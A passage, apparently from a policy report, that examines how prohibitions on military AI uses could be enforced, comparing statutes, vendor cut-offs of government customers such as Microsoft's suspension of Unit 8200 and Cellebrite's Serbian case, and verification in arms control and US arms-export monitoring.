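Existing statutes on military AI mostly require reports. The 2024 defence act requires the department to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but neither act prohibits them.

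Senator Kelly's addition to the fiscal 2027 defence bill is meant to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, so the provision may still change or be dropped. The word "responsibility" leaves room for interpretation, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each target. The bipartisan Senate bill from October could give Congress more information about AI contractors, but it would not ban either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

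### Whether a statute escapes the interpretation problem

Officials are the first to interpret statutes, as they are with contracts. But a statute can involve people who have powers that no vendor has.

Congress can refuse to fund a programme, as it did in 2003 with Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that planned to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The law ended the project but exempted some foreign intelligence tools, which were described in a classified annex. Journalists later reported that work on several of the project's tools had continued elsewhere in the government. A funding ban that names a programme is easy to check, but the government can avoid it fairly easily by moving the work. A ban on funding an activity, such as analysing Americans' location data in bulk, would be harder to avoid that way.

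A broader ban can also fail because of its wording. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Staff of the National Security Council kept helping the rebels, and a government lawyer advised that the council fell outside the ban. A military AI statute would face the same problem if it covered only listed agencies or left "surveillance" undefined.

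Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can demand an agency's records, which Anthropic could not do. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review how the FBI obtained records without a judge's approval. The 2007 report found that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 letters claiming emergencies, many of which did not exist. Because Congress had required the review in advance, the inspector general did not need a whistleblower or a phone company's complaint to begin it.

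The Pentagon's inspector general is less independent. The secretary of defense can block an investigation to protect national security, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

Courts can correct a narrow reading only after someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged surveillance under Section 702. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because the challengers could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The people in the Denver example would face the same obstacle, since nobody would tell them about the query.

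Secret legal opinions are the hardest problem for a statute to solve. While the inspector general was investigating the FBI's letters, the bureau began to argue that it could sometimes obtain phone records without legal process or an emergency. The Office of Legal Counsel supported the argument in a 2010 opinion. The inspector general revealed that the opinion existed, and EFF sued to see it. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the government keep it secret. Congress had passed a statute and ordered an audit, and the inspector general had carried it out, but the public still could not read the executive's interpretation of the law.

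Congress can require more openness than this. Since 2015 the government has had to review significant opinions of the surveillance court and publish as much of them as it can, but that duty does not cover the executive branch's own legal opinions. An AI statute could extend the duty to those opinions, or at least require the department to send Congress any opinion that narrows a prohibition before relying on it.

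A well-drafted statute would therefore make violations easier to detect than a contract would, and it would bind the buyer whichever model it used. It would not give Americans an independent ruling before the government acts unless Congress also required a warrant or created a body that could refuse permission. A contractual prohibition can still help, because a vendor that controls access may be able to stop a use while officials and judges argue about whether the law forbids it.

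## Vendors that cut off government customers, and one contract that forbids it

Technology companies have cut off government customers for suspected misuse several times, mostly outside the United States. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft and three Israeli companies that sell tools for getting into phones. Each company had a written limit on use, but outsiders usually found the suspected breach.

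### How Microsoft investigated without reading the customer's files

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the NSA, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried The Guardian's reporting, the project began after a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre and let officers play back the calls of an entire population.

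Microsoft missed this in its first review. In May 2025 it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no breach of its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. But the calls were on Microsoft's cloud, so that limit does not explain the failure.

The Guardian published its investigation with two Israeli outlets on August 6. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services. The reviewers did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft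 had promised its customers privacy.

Storage figures cannot show what the files contain. Smith, Microsoft's president, credited The Guardian's sources with information that the company "could not access". Microsoft's records helped because journalists had already told it which customer, which country and what kind of data to look for. An AI vendor that sees only the volume and timing of requests could also test a specific allegation, but it would struggle to find misuse on its own.

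Fifty days after the article, on September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It relied on its standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. If the terms had banned only illegal surveillance, the ministry could have replied that Israeli law allowed the project. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft therefore did not need to prove what was in the files before it acted.

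Unit 8200 had already moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of The Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had reason to play down the effect, but according to the AP report, carried by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

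Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. It promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, to review them again when circumstances change, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. It is also reconsidering how it manages staff who hold foreign security clearances. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some Israeli employees had not told headquarters everything they knew about Unit 8200's use of Azure. Several employees who managed the unit's projects had served in it. According to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the head of the Israeli business left and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management.

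When an AI company relies on cleared employees to monitor a classified deployment, as OpenAI says it will, those employees may see misuse that headquarters cannot. But they may also sympathise with the customer or be legally unable to report what they see.

In December 2026, after the partial cut-off, two advocacy groups filed a Dutch privacy complaint against Microsoft over a different system, an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the groups cite whistleblower evidence linking the app to data at Microsoft's Dutch facility.

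### The check that Italy refused

Paragon Solutions sells Graphite, spyware that can read encrypted messages on a phone. The company says its terms forbid customers from targeting journalists illegally. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp warned Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, that it believed a spyware company had attacked his phone and that it had disrupted the company's activities, according to CPJ's *Italian investigative journalist Francesco Cancellato targeted with Paragon spyware* (2025).

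Paragon and Italy agree that Paragon offered to help find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato and that Italy declined, but they disagree about what followed. Paragon told the newspaper Haaretz that it cancelled its Italian contracts because of the refusal, according to LaPresse's *Spyware Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case* (2025). Italian authorities said they rejected the offer on national security grounds, according to Value The Markets' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*.

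COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italian intelligence, gave a different account of the break. According to its report, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore, the two intelligence agencies suspended Graphite themselves on February 14, pending the committee's inquiry, and the contract was later terminated "anyway". The government had told parliament on February 12 that the contract was still in force. Paragon said it had stopped providing the spyware when the allegation became public, and ARY News reported that it was unclear when the contract ended. The accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because Paragon could have suspended its service before either side formally ended the contract.

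Graphite's logs might have settled the question. According to COPASIR, Graphite records every use on a server that the customer controls. The customer cannot delete these logs, and Paragon cannot read them. COPASIR inspected the agencies and found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato.

In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that Cancellato had been hacked. *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2026) reports that the hackers reached him and two immigration activists at the same time in late 2024, which suggested a single campaign. Italy's government still denies any involvement in the hacking of the journalist. The prosecutors' finding also supported earlier forensic work by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In the group's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with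 Paragon Spyware* (2026), researcher John Scott-Railton asks why earlier official investigations had not confirmed the hack. COPASIR's check did not resolve the case. It may have looked in the wrong place, or another customer may have been responsible.

### Phone-search tools that kept working

Cellebrite makes UFED, a tool that police connect to a seized phone to unlock it and copy its contents. Law Insider's *Common use of Invocation of Disabling Code Clause in Contracts* reproduces a term from two of the company's licences that lets it disable the software without the customer's consent if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has used, is using or will use the software illegally. Cellebrite is not liable if it disables the software in good faith.

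In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the country's security agency had used Cellebrite's tools to get into the phones of activists and journalists. Cellebrite (2024) announced an investigation on December 16. On February 25, 71 days later, it stopped "the relevant customers", which it did not name, from using its products. Serbian authorities had detained a student activist on December 25, and Amnesty later found that they had used Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone. A temporary suspension at the start of the investigation might have prevented that search.

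In April 2025, two months after the cut-off, Serbia's interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year agreement, according to SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*. Amnesty International, in *Serbia* (2025), had called for all further exports of such technology to stop until Serbia had effective, independent oversight.

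Cellebrite had more trouble cutting off Russia, where it cancelled its contracts in March 2021. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* found that Russian authorities used Cellebrite's UFED tool on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist, around June 17 that year. A Russian government forensic report confirmed this. UFED could work offline, and much of it kept working without updates. Cellebrite's licence allowed it to disable the software remotely, but earlier reporting suggested that this function was missing or ineffective.

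Gee (2026), responding for Cellebrite in *Response Requested*, said that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized" and that the old hardware would not work on modern phones. The tool still opened Pivovarov's phone three months after the cancellation, though the claim about modern phones may be true today. Cellebrite now says it is moving all customers to subscriptions, so that devices stop working when a licence expires. A model installed on a government's own computers raises the same problem, because it could keep working after the vendor cancels.

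Cellebrite has not applied its limits consistently. Citizen Lab also confirmed that its tools were used against activists in Kenya and Jordan, but found no sign that the company had cancelled those contracts. According to Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril*, Cellebrite responded to questions about Jordan by saying that it does not "comment on specifics". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alleged abuse of Cellebrite’s forensic extraction technology against Kenyan activist* asks what evidence would be enough to trigger an investigation if the Kenyan evidence was not. Citizen Lab wants Cellebrite to leave a mark on each searched phone that identifies the customer. Scott-Railton argues in The Record's *Russia used Cellebrite tool after company pulled out of country* that such marks would end the company's "plausible deniability".

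### NSO's logs and terminations

NSO Group's Pegasus spyware can take over a phone remotely. NSO says its contracts allow customers to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, and require them to hand over system logs when it investigates suspected misuse. It says it can cut off a customer that refuses. On paper, these terms come close to an enforceable ban on other uses.

NSO did use these powers in one case that reached a British court. In August 2020 it warned the lawyers of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, that someone might have used Pegasus against her and her legal team. A Citizen Lab researcher had independently spotted the hacking and raised the alarm the same day. NSO ended the customer's contract by December. The High Court later found that agents of Sheikh Mohammed were responsible, which he denied.

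The abuse went on much longer in Jordan, where Citizen Lab and its partners have identified 39 cases of Pegasus targeting between 2019 and 2023. Court documents made public in 2024 showed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse, but the company does not name them, so outsiders cannot compare its decisions with the known cases. Terminations have not always lasted. The New York Times reported that NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then resumed the work with the Israeli government's encouragement.

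The documents came from WhatsApp's lawsuit over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, in which a federal judge in California held NSO liable for the hacking in December 2024. NSO had long argued that its customers operate Pegasus and that it cannot see whom they target. The evidence showed that a customer only had to enter a phone number and start the installation, and NSO's system handled the remaining steps. The evidence did not prove that NSO watched each target, but a company that runs the delivery system could build in more oversight than NSO claimed was possible.

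### The contract that rules out a cut-off

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported, from leaked documents and interviews, that the agreement forbids both companies from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly wanted the term because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would press the companies to withdraw.

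Google has said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to the government's use. Both accounts could be accurate, since a usage policy can apply to a customer that the vendor has no right to suspend. The vendor could then complain about a breach but not stop it. Google's reported promise not to veto the Pentagon's lawful operations is narrower, because it concerns decisions about operations rather than access to the service.

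The Guardian also reported that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and that refusing some Israeli demands hurt its chances. If Unit 8200 did move its archive to Amazon, it left a vendor that could cut it off for one that had agreed not to. A buyer with several willing suppliers can avoid enforceable limits by choosing one that agrees to waive them.

### Comparing the cut-offs

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Paragon and Italy | Cellebrite and Serbia | NSO and Dubai |
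|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit | No mass surveillance of civilians | No illegal targeting of journalists | Legally authorised use only | Only terrorism and serious crime |
| Who raised the alarm | Journalists | WhatsApp | Amnesty International | NSO and a Citizen Lab researcher |
| What the vendor could see | Its own business records | Not the customer's logs | Not disclosed | Logs, if the customer cooperated |
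| Who decided | Microsoft | Disputed | Cellebrite | NSO |
| What ended | Some storage and AI services | The contracts | Use by unnamed customers | The contract |
| Time from alarm to cut-off | 50 days | 14 days to suspension, by Italy's account | 71 days | About four months |
| What the customer did next | Had already moved the data | Denied hacking the journalist | Bought licences from a reseller | Denied responsibility |

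Four cases are too few to show how often vendors enforce their limits. They are also an unusual sample, because journalists, researchers or a court made them public. Vendors may have quietly cut off other customers, and many breaches have probably never become known.

None of these customers had the Pentagon's power over its suppliers. Serbia could not shut Cellebrite out of the company's main markets, and Israel's defence ministry could not bar Microsoft from American government work. The US government can do that to an American vendor, as Anthropic's case shows. Microsoft acted against a foreign military and kept most of that customer's business, though Lawfare describes the decision more broadly, as a sign that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance.

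### What should trigger a suspension

A trigger is an event defined in the contract that starts a consequence such as suspension. The most demanding trigger is a proven breach, and none of these vendors waited for a court to find one. In Italy, prosecutors took more than 13 months to confirm that someone had hacked Cancellato, and even then they had not established who did it. If the contract had required proof against the Italian government, Graphite would have kept running throughout.

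A credible allegation is much easier to establish. Cellebrite's "reasonably believes" clause sets a similar standard, and its protection for good-faith decisions limits the consequences of a mistake. But people can disagree about what is credible, and a vendor can ignore evidence against a valuable customer. The contract should therefore list the evidence that counts, such as a forensic report from an agreed laboratory or a written finding by an inspector general, and require the vendor to open an inquiry when it receives any.

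A vendor can prove a customer's refusal to cooperate with a check more easily than a breach, because both parties see the refusal. The vendor needs only a valid request, a deadline and the customer's reply, whereas proving a breach requires showing what the customer did in secret and that the ban covered it. The customer also holds the evidence, so it can usually avoid suspension by letting someone inspect it.

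Whether a vendor suspends service could depend on which kind of breach it has to prove. Suppose it would lose four times as much from a wrongful suspension as it would gain from stopping a real breach. It would then need to be more than 80% sure of winning before suspending. In the Denver example, the vendor had roughly a 41% chance of proving a breach, if the disputed points were independent. It might be 95% sure if the customer had plainly refused a check that the contract required.

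Governments sometimes have good reasons to refuse a vendor's request to check how its product was used. Italy did not want a foreign spyware company looking into its intelligence operations, and the Pentagon would object at least as strongly. A refusal should not count as proof of misuse, since agencies that follow the rules also have secrets to protect. The contract needs a check that the buyer can accept, such as an inspector with the right clearance who reads only the relevant logs and reports only whether the use complied. It should limit how often the vendor can ask, or the vendor could make repeated requests to provoke a refusal. If new evidence appears after a check finds no misuse, as happened with both Microsoft and COPASIR, the vendor should be able to ask again.

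Loss of monitoring is the trigger that needs the least proof, because the vendor knows at once when a system stops sending agreed records and does not have to accuse anyone. A term allowing suspension on this ground would have let Bitmanagement act when the Navy disabled its usage tracking in 2015. Network faults can also interrupt the records, so the buyer needs a short period to restore them before a suspension begins. For software on the buyer's own machines, the licence could expire unless both sides renew it, much as some sanctions return automatically unless a vote prevents it. Under ordinary US procurement terms, any of these triggers would have to be in the government contract itself.

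### Why a partial suspension is easier to use

Microsoft disabled the services linked to the surveillance archive and kept supplying cybersecurity to Israel. Ending the whole relationship would have put that work at risk and harmed Microsoft far more if it had misread the evidence. A vendor faces the same problem when a military uses one model for logistics, translation and intelligence analysis. Cutting off all access over one suspicious query could endanger people who had nothing to do with it, so the vendor will hesitate.

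A vendor that suspends only one programme loses less if it is wrong about a breach. If its possible loss were half the value of stopping a real breach, it would need to be only 33% sure before suspending, so the 41% chance in the Denver example would be enough. But if the buyer could easily move the work to another account, the suspension might achieve only half as much. The threshold would then rise to 50%, and the vendor would again hold back.

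The contract should therefore provide for suspending a defined activity, not just one subscription, wherever the buyer performs it, including through resellers and other accounts. It should also require the buyer to preserve its data and logs once it receives notice, because Unit 8200 moved its archive in days and Microsoft took seven weeks to announce a decision.

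## Verification in arms control and arms exports

Governments have spent decades negotiating checks on each other's nuclear material, chemical plants and missiles, often with adversaries that had good reasons to keep inspectors out. They also restrict what foreign buyers may do with exported weapons. These restrictions are the closest parallel to a prohibition on AI use, except that the government is the seller.

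### How nuclear inspectors count

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors mainly check whether a government's nuclear material is where it should be, and they do not have to judge the government's intentions.

The state first declares its material and gives the agency the design of each facility. The operator then keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with a physical count:

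material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Seals show inspectors whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit, and cameras record movements in between. Inspectors also take their own measurements because a state can falsify its records. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists other ways to deceive them, such as borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummies.

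The agency also had to decide how much missing material matters. It defined a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It then estimated how quickly a state with everything else ready could turn each material into weapon components, and set standard periods for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Standard detection goal |
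|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to agency guidance quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is how long a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon components. The detection goal for metal falls well short of this standard, since a state could finish the components about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline.

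A state could hide a slow diversion within the measurement error at a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent counts.

When a state's information is inadequate, the International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection beyond the routine ones. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation, but the inspectors' samples indicated several. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and announced a month later that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could not compel access, but its board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the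 Security Council without first proving what the sites contained.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Its assurance is weakest for the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which choose the facilities they offer for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International reports that for these states the agency could conclude only that nuclear material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as their agreements allow. An AI vendor would get similarly limited assurance if the Pentagon chose which deployments an inspector saw.

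### Inspections that the accused state cannot block

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state must permit it. The procedure runs to a timetable:

1. The accuser gives the location and its concern to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty.
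2. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors enter the country. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours.
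4. The inspectors have up to 84 hours to do their work, unless the accused state agrees to more.

Within the site, the two sides negotiate "managed access", which lets inspectors investigate the concern without seeing everything. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty. It can also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way.

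The Chemical Weapons Convention also prevents last-minute disputes over who inspects. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only specially designated inspectors may conduct challenge inspections. A state can object to an individual inspector in advance, but not after it receives notice of an inspection.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited the centre the year before and reported nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations.

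A state that requests an inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal intelligence to explain its suspicion, and the accused state can retaliate with a request of its own. A guilty state also has up to five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site for much of that time, but if the state cleans up anyway, it gets an official report with no findings against it. Governments have therefore preferred private consultations and, in Syria, fact-finding missions created for the purpose.

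A vendor that could demand an inspection of the Pentagon would have even more reason to hesitate. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they don't require an accusation. The OPCW's routine inspections have a much better record than its challenge inspections. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, and routine inspections continue at industrial plants.

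### Proving a point without showing the weapon

The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviets let the Americans X-ray part of a missile inside its container. The image let inspectors tell the two types apart without revealing the full design.

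New START, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept under covers. If the host said a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

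Counting covered objects does not prove that they are real warheads. A detector could prove it, but its full readings would reveal design secrets. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on a solution called an information barrier. The detector and its computer sit inside a shielded box, which shows inspectors only a green or red light, not the measurements. In one version, the light turned green if the container held more than an agreed mass of weapon-grade plutonium.

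The host fears that such a box leaks secrets, and the inspector fears that it shows green whatever it measures. They can reduce these fears by designing the box together and building several identical copies. The inspector then chooses one copy at random for the measurement and another to take apart. Britain and Norway built a joint prototype to test this approach.

Physicists at Princeton proposed a method in 2014 that avoids measuring the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 300 counts in a particular detector. The host secretly preloads the detector with 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,000, a number both sides already know. A fake produces a different total in at least one detector. The inspector randomly chooses which preloaded detectors to use on which warhead, so the host cannot pair a fake with detectors loaded to hide it.

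The three-way project ended in 2002, and no arms control treaty has yet required an information barrier. The method has worked in demonstrations, but no one has had to use it to settle a real accusation.

### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from United Nations sanctions. If Iran cheated, the Security Council would normally have to vote for new sanctions, and Russia or China could veto them. The negotiators avoided this with a procedure that became known as "snapback". Under Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could report "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). Any permanent member could veto that continuation, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions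 on their own.

The deal used a similar idea for access to suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on an inspection. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply. Iran had a vote on the commission but could not block access, even if Russia and China voted with it.

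The Council's members agreed on the consequence of a breach but did not settle whether a country that had left the deal could still invoke it. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, but his administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed the country as a participant. Most members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, less than two months before their power to do so was due to expire. They called Iran's violations "clear and deliberate" and offered to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. On September 19 the Council voted on a draft under which the earlier sanctions would "remain terminated" (Jewish Virtual Library, 2025). Four members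 voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations record. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China tried and failed to delay the process, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but it set back efforts to resume inspections. Inspectors had been unable to check Iran's roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten significant quantities, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. Iran agreed in September to a plan for resuming inspections, but moved to suspend that agreement after snapback, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An automatic penalty can avoid the accused party's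 veto, but it can't make other countries enforce it or ensure that inspections continue.

### How the United States checks on its arms buyers

The Arms Export Control Act lets foreign governments use American weapons only for a short list of purposes, chiefly "internal security" and "legitimate self-defense", but defines neither term. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* notes that the president or Congress must settle disputes over their meaning. The exporter therefore makes the final interpretation, which an AI vendor dealing with the Pentagon does not. Arms agreements since late 1999 must also state that the United States may verify credible reports of misuse.

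American officials have two main programmes for end-use monitoring, which means checking that buyers use delivered equipment as they promised. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies export under licence. In fiscal 2025 it began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. About 27% of the closed cases had unfavourable results. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. Officials can deny a licence after an unfavourable result, so they do not need to prove that a buyer who refused a check had misused anything.

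The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers sales and gifts from one government to another. For ordinary equipment, American officials in each country must look at one or more items every quarter, usually during other work. Sensitive equipment, such as some missiles and night-vision devices, requires a yearly count by serial number and an inspection of the storage site.

War makes even these counts difficult. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that in June 2023 inventories were behind for 59%, by value, of the sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine. The Intercept (2025) reported that later reviews found a marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. Noury (2025) reports that in Israel, the share of items under enhanced monitoring for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69% before the war in Gaza to 44% by November 2024. Officials also could not track 42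 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already put much of the equipment to use.

Inspectors need clear instructions even for simple tasks. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025) called for clearer checklists and more detailed guidance on how to verify each physical security requirement in its *Audit of End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Transferred to U.S. Southern Command*. Inspectors also need independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a conflict of interest in the Commerce Department's checks on firearms exports because an employee could help an American company sell to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

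### Knowing where a weapon is but not what it does

A complete serial-number count would not show whether the buyer had kept its promise about how it would use the equipment. Officials told the GAO that Golden Sentry checks whether a buyer still has the equipment and stores it securely (*Northern Triangle*, 2022). They had not designed it to verify how the buyer uses the equipment, although the law calls for reasonable assurance about that use as far as practicable.

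The Pentagon gave Guatemala's government Jeeps for border security and other operations, and Guatemalan officials allegedly used some of them to intimidate American embassy staff. An inspector counting vehicles would have found every Jeep with its intended recipient and missed the alleged misuse. According to The Washington Times (2022), the Pentagon told the GAO that its visits "do not include observation of the recipient's operational use". In a letter published by Vote Smart, US senators quoted the Pentagon as saying it was "not feasible" to monitor use, partly because it lacked staff and access to combat zones. The GAO asked for an evaluation of whether Golden Sentry, the Pentagon's monitoring program, can detect misuse, but the Pentagon had not completed one as of December 2025.

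Officials therefore often depend on others to report misuse, just as Microsoft depended on others in the case of Unit 8200. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations of arms agreements, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Officials had learned of 12 from the news or social media, and foreign governments had reported 15 themselves.

Difficulties continued after detection. Of the 53 cases still open, the State Department had known about 23 for more than three years. One official could not remember a report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. While 12 of the incidents were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the countries involved. Some officials hesitated to report even poor storage of night-vision devices for fear of harming relations with the buyer.

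In one case, the State Department looked into a report that a buyer was using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes. It found no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft. The department told its embassy to clarify the terms, but the buyer had already benefited from their vagueness.

A large penalty may also discourage officials from finding a breach. A formal finding of a "substantial violation" makes a country ineligible for further arms sales, though the president can waive part of the ban. Between 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, and 2012, no president or Congress made such a finding. From 2019 to early 2025, the State Department reported three violations to Congress and classed all three as not substantial. In the earlier model, a very large penalty F can reduce q, the chance that the decider finds a breach, if it would also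 hurt the decider.

### The cluster-bomb suspension of 1982

Presidents have more often suspended deliveries without deciding whether the buyer broke its promise. The best-known case began with a limit on use that the buyer interpreted for itself.

Israel promised in 1952 to use American weapons for "legitimate self-defense", a term the agreement did not define. In 1976 it made a narrower promise about cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It agreed to use them only against military targets and only against organised Arab armies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scholar documents widespread Beirut cluster bombing*.

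Two years later, the State Department said that Israel had broken the restrictions in southern Lebanon, according to NZPA's *Israelis used outlawed bombs*. A Department of Defense memorandum from that April, *Israeli Use of CBUs* (1978), recommended against suspending every delivery covered by special agreements. It suggested asking Israel whether the use had broken Israeli military rules and whether Israel would punish anyone, and raised the possibility of sending American experts to review Israel's controls. The United States did not suspend any deliveries.

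Israel used the weapons in Lebanon again in 1982, including in Beirut. Its embassy spokesman argued that the Palestine Liberation Organization had so many fighters and heavy weapons that it was "very much a regular army". On that reading, a promise to use the weapons only against organised armies allowed their use against a group that was not a state's army.

President Reagan suspended deliveries in July. JTA reported that the State Department stressed this was a policy decision, not a finding that Israel had violated the secret agreement. The administration could therefore act within weeks without resolving what "army" meant. But the suspension had limited effect because Israel kept large stocks and made its own cluster weapons. By October, a State Department official conceded that the promised investigation might never produce findings.

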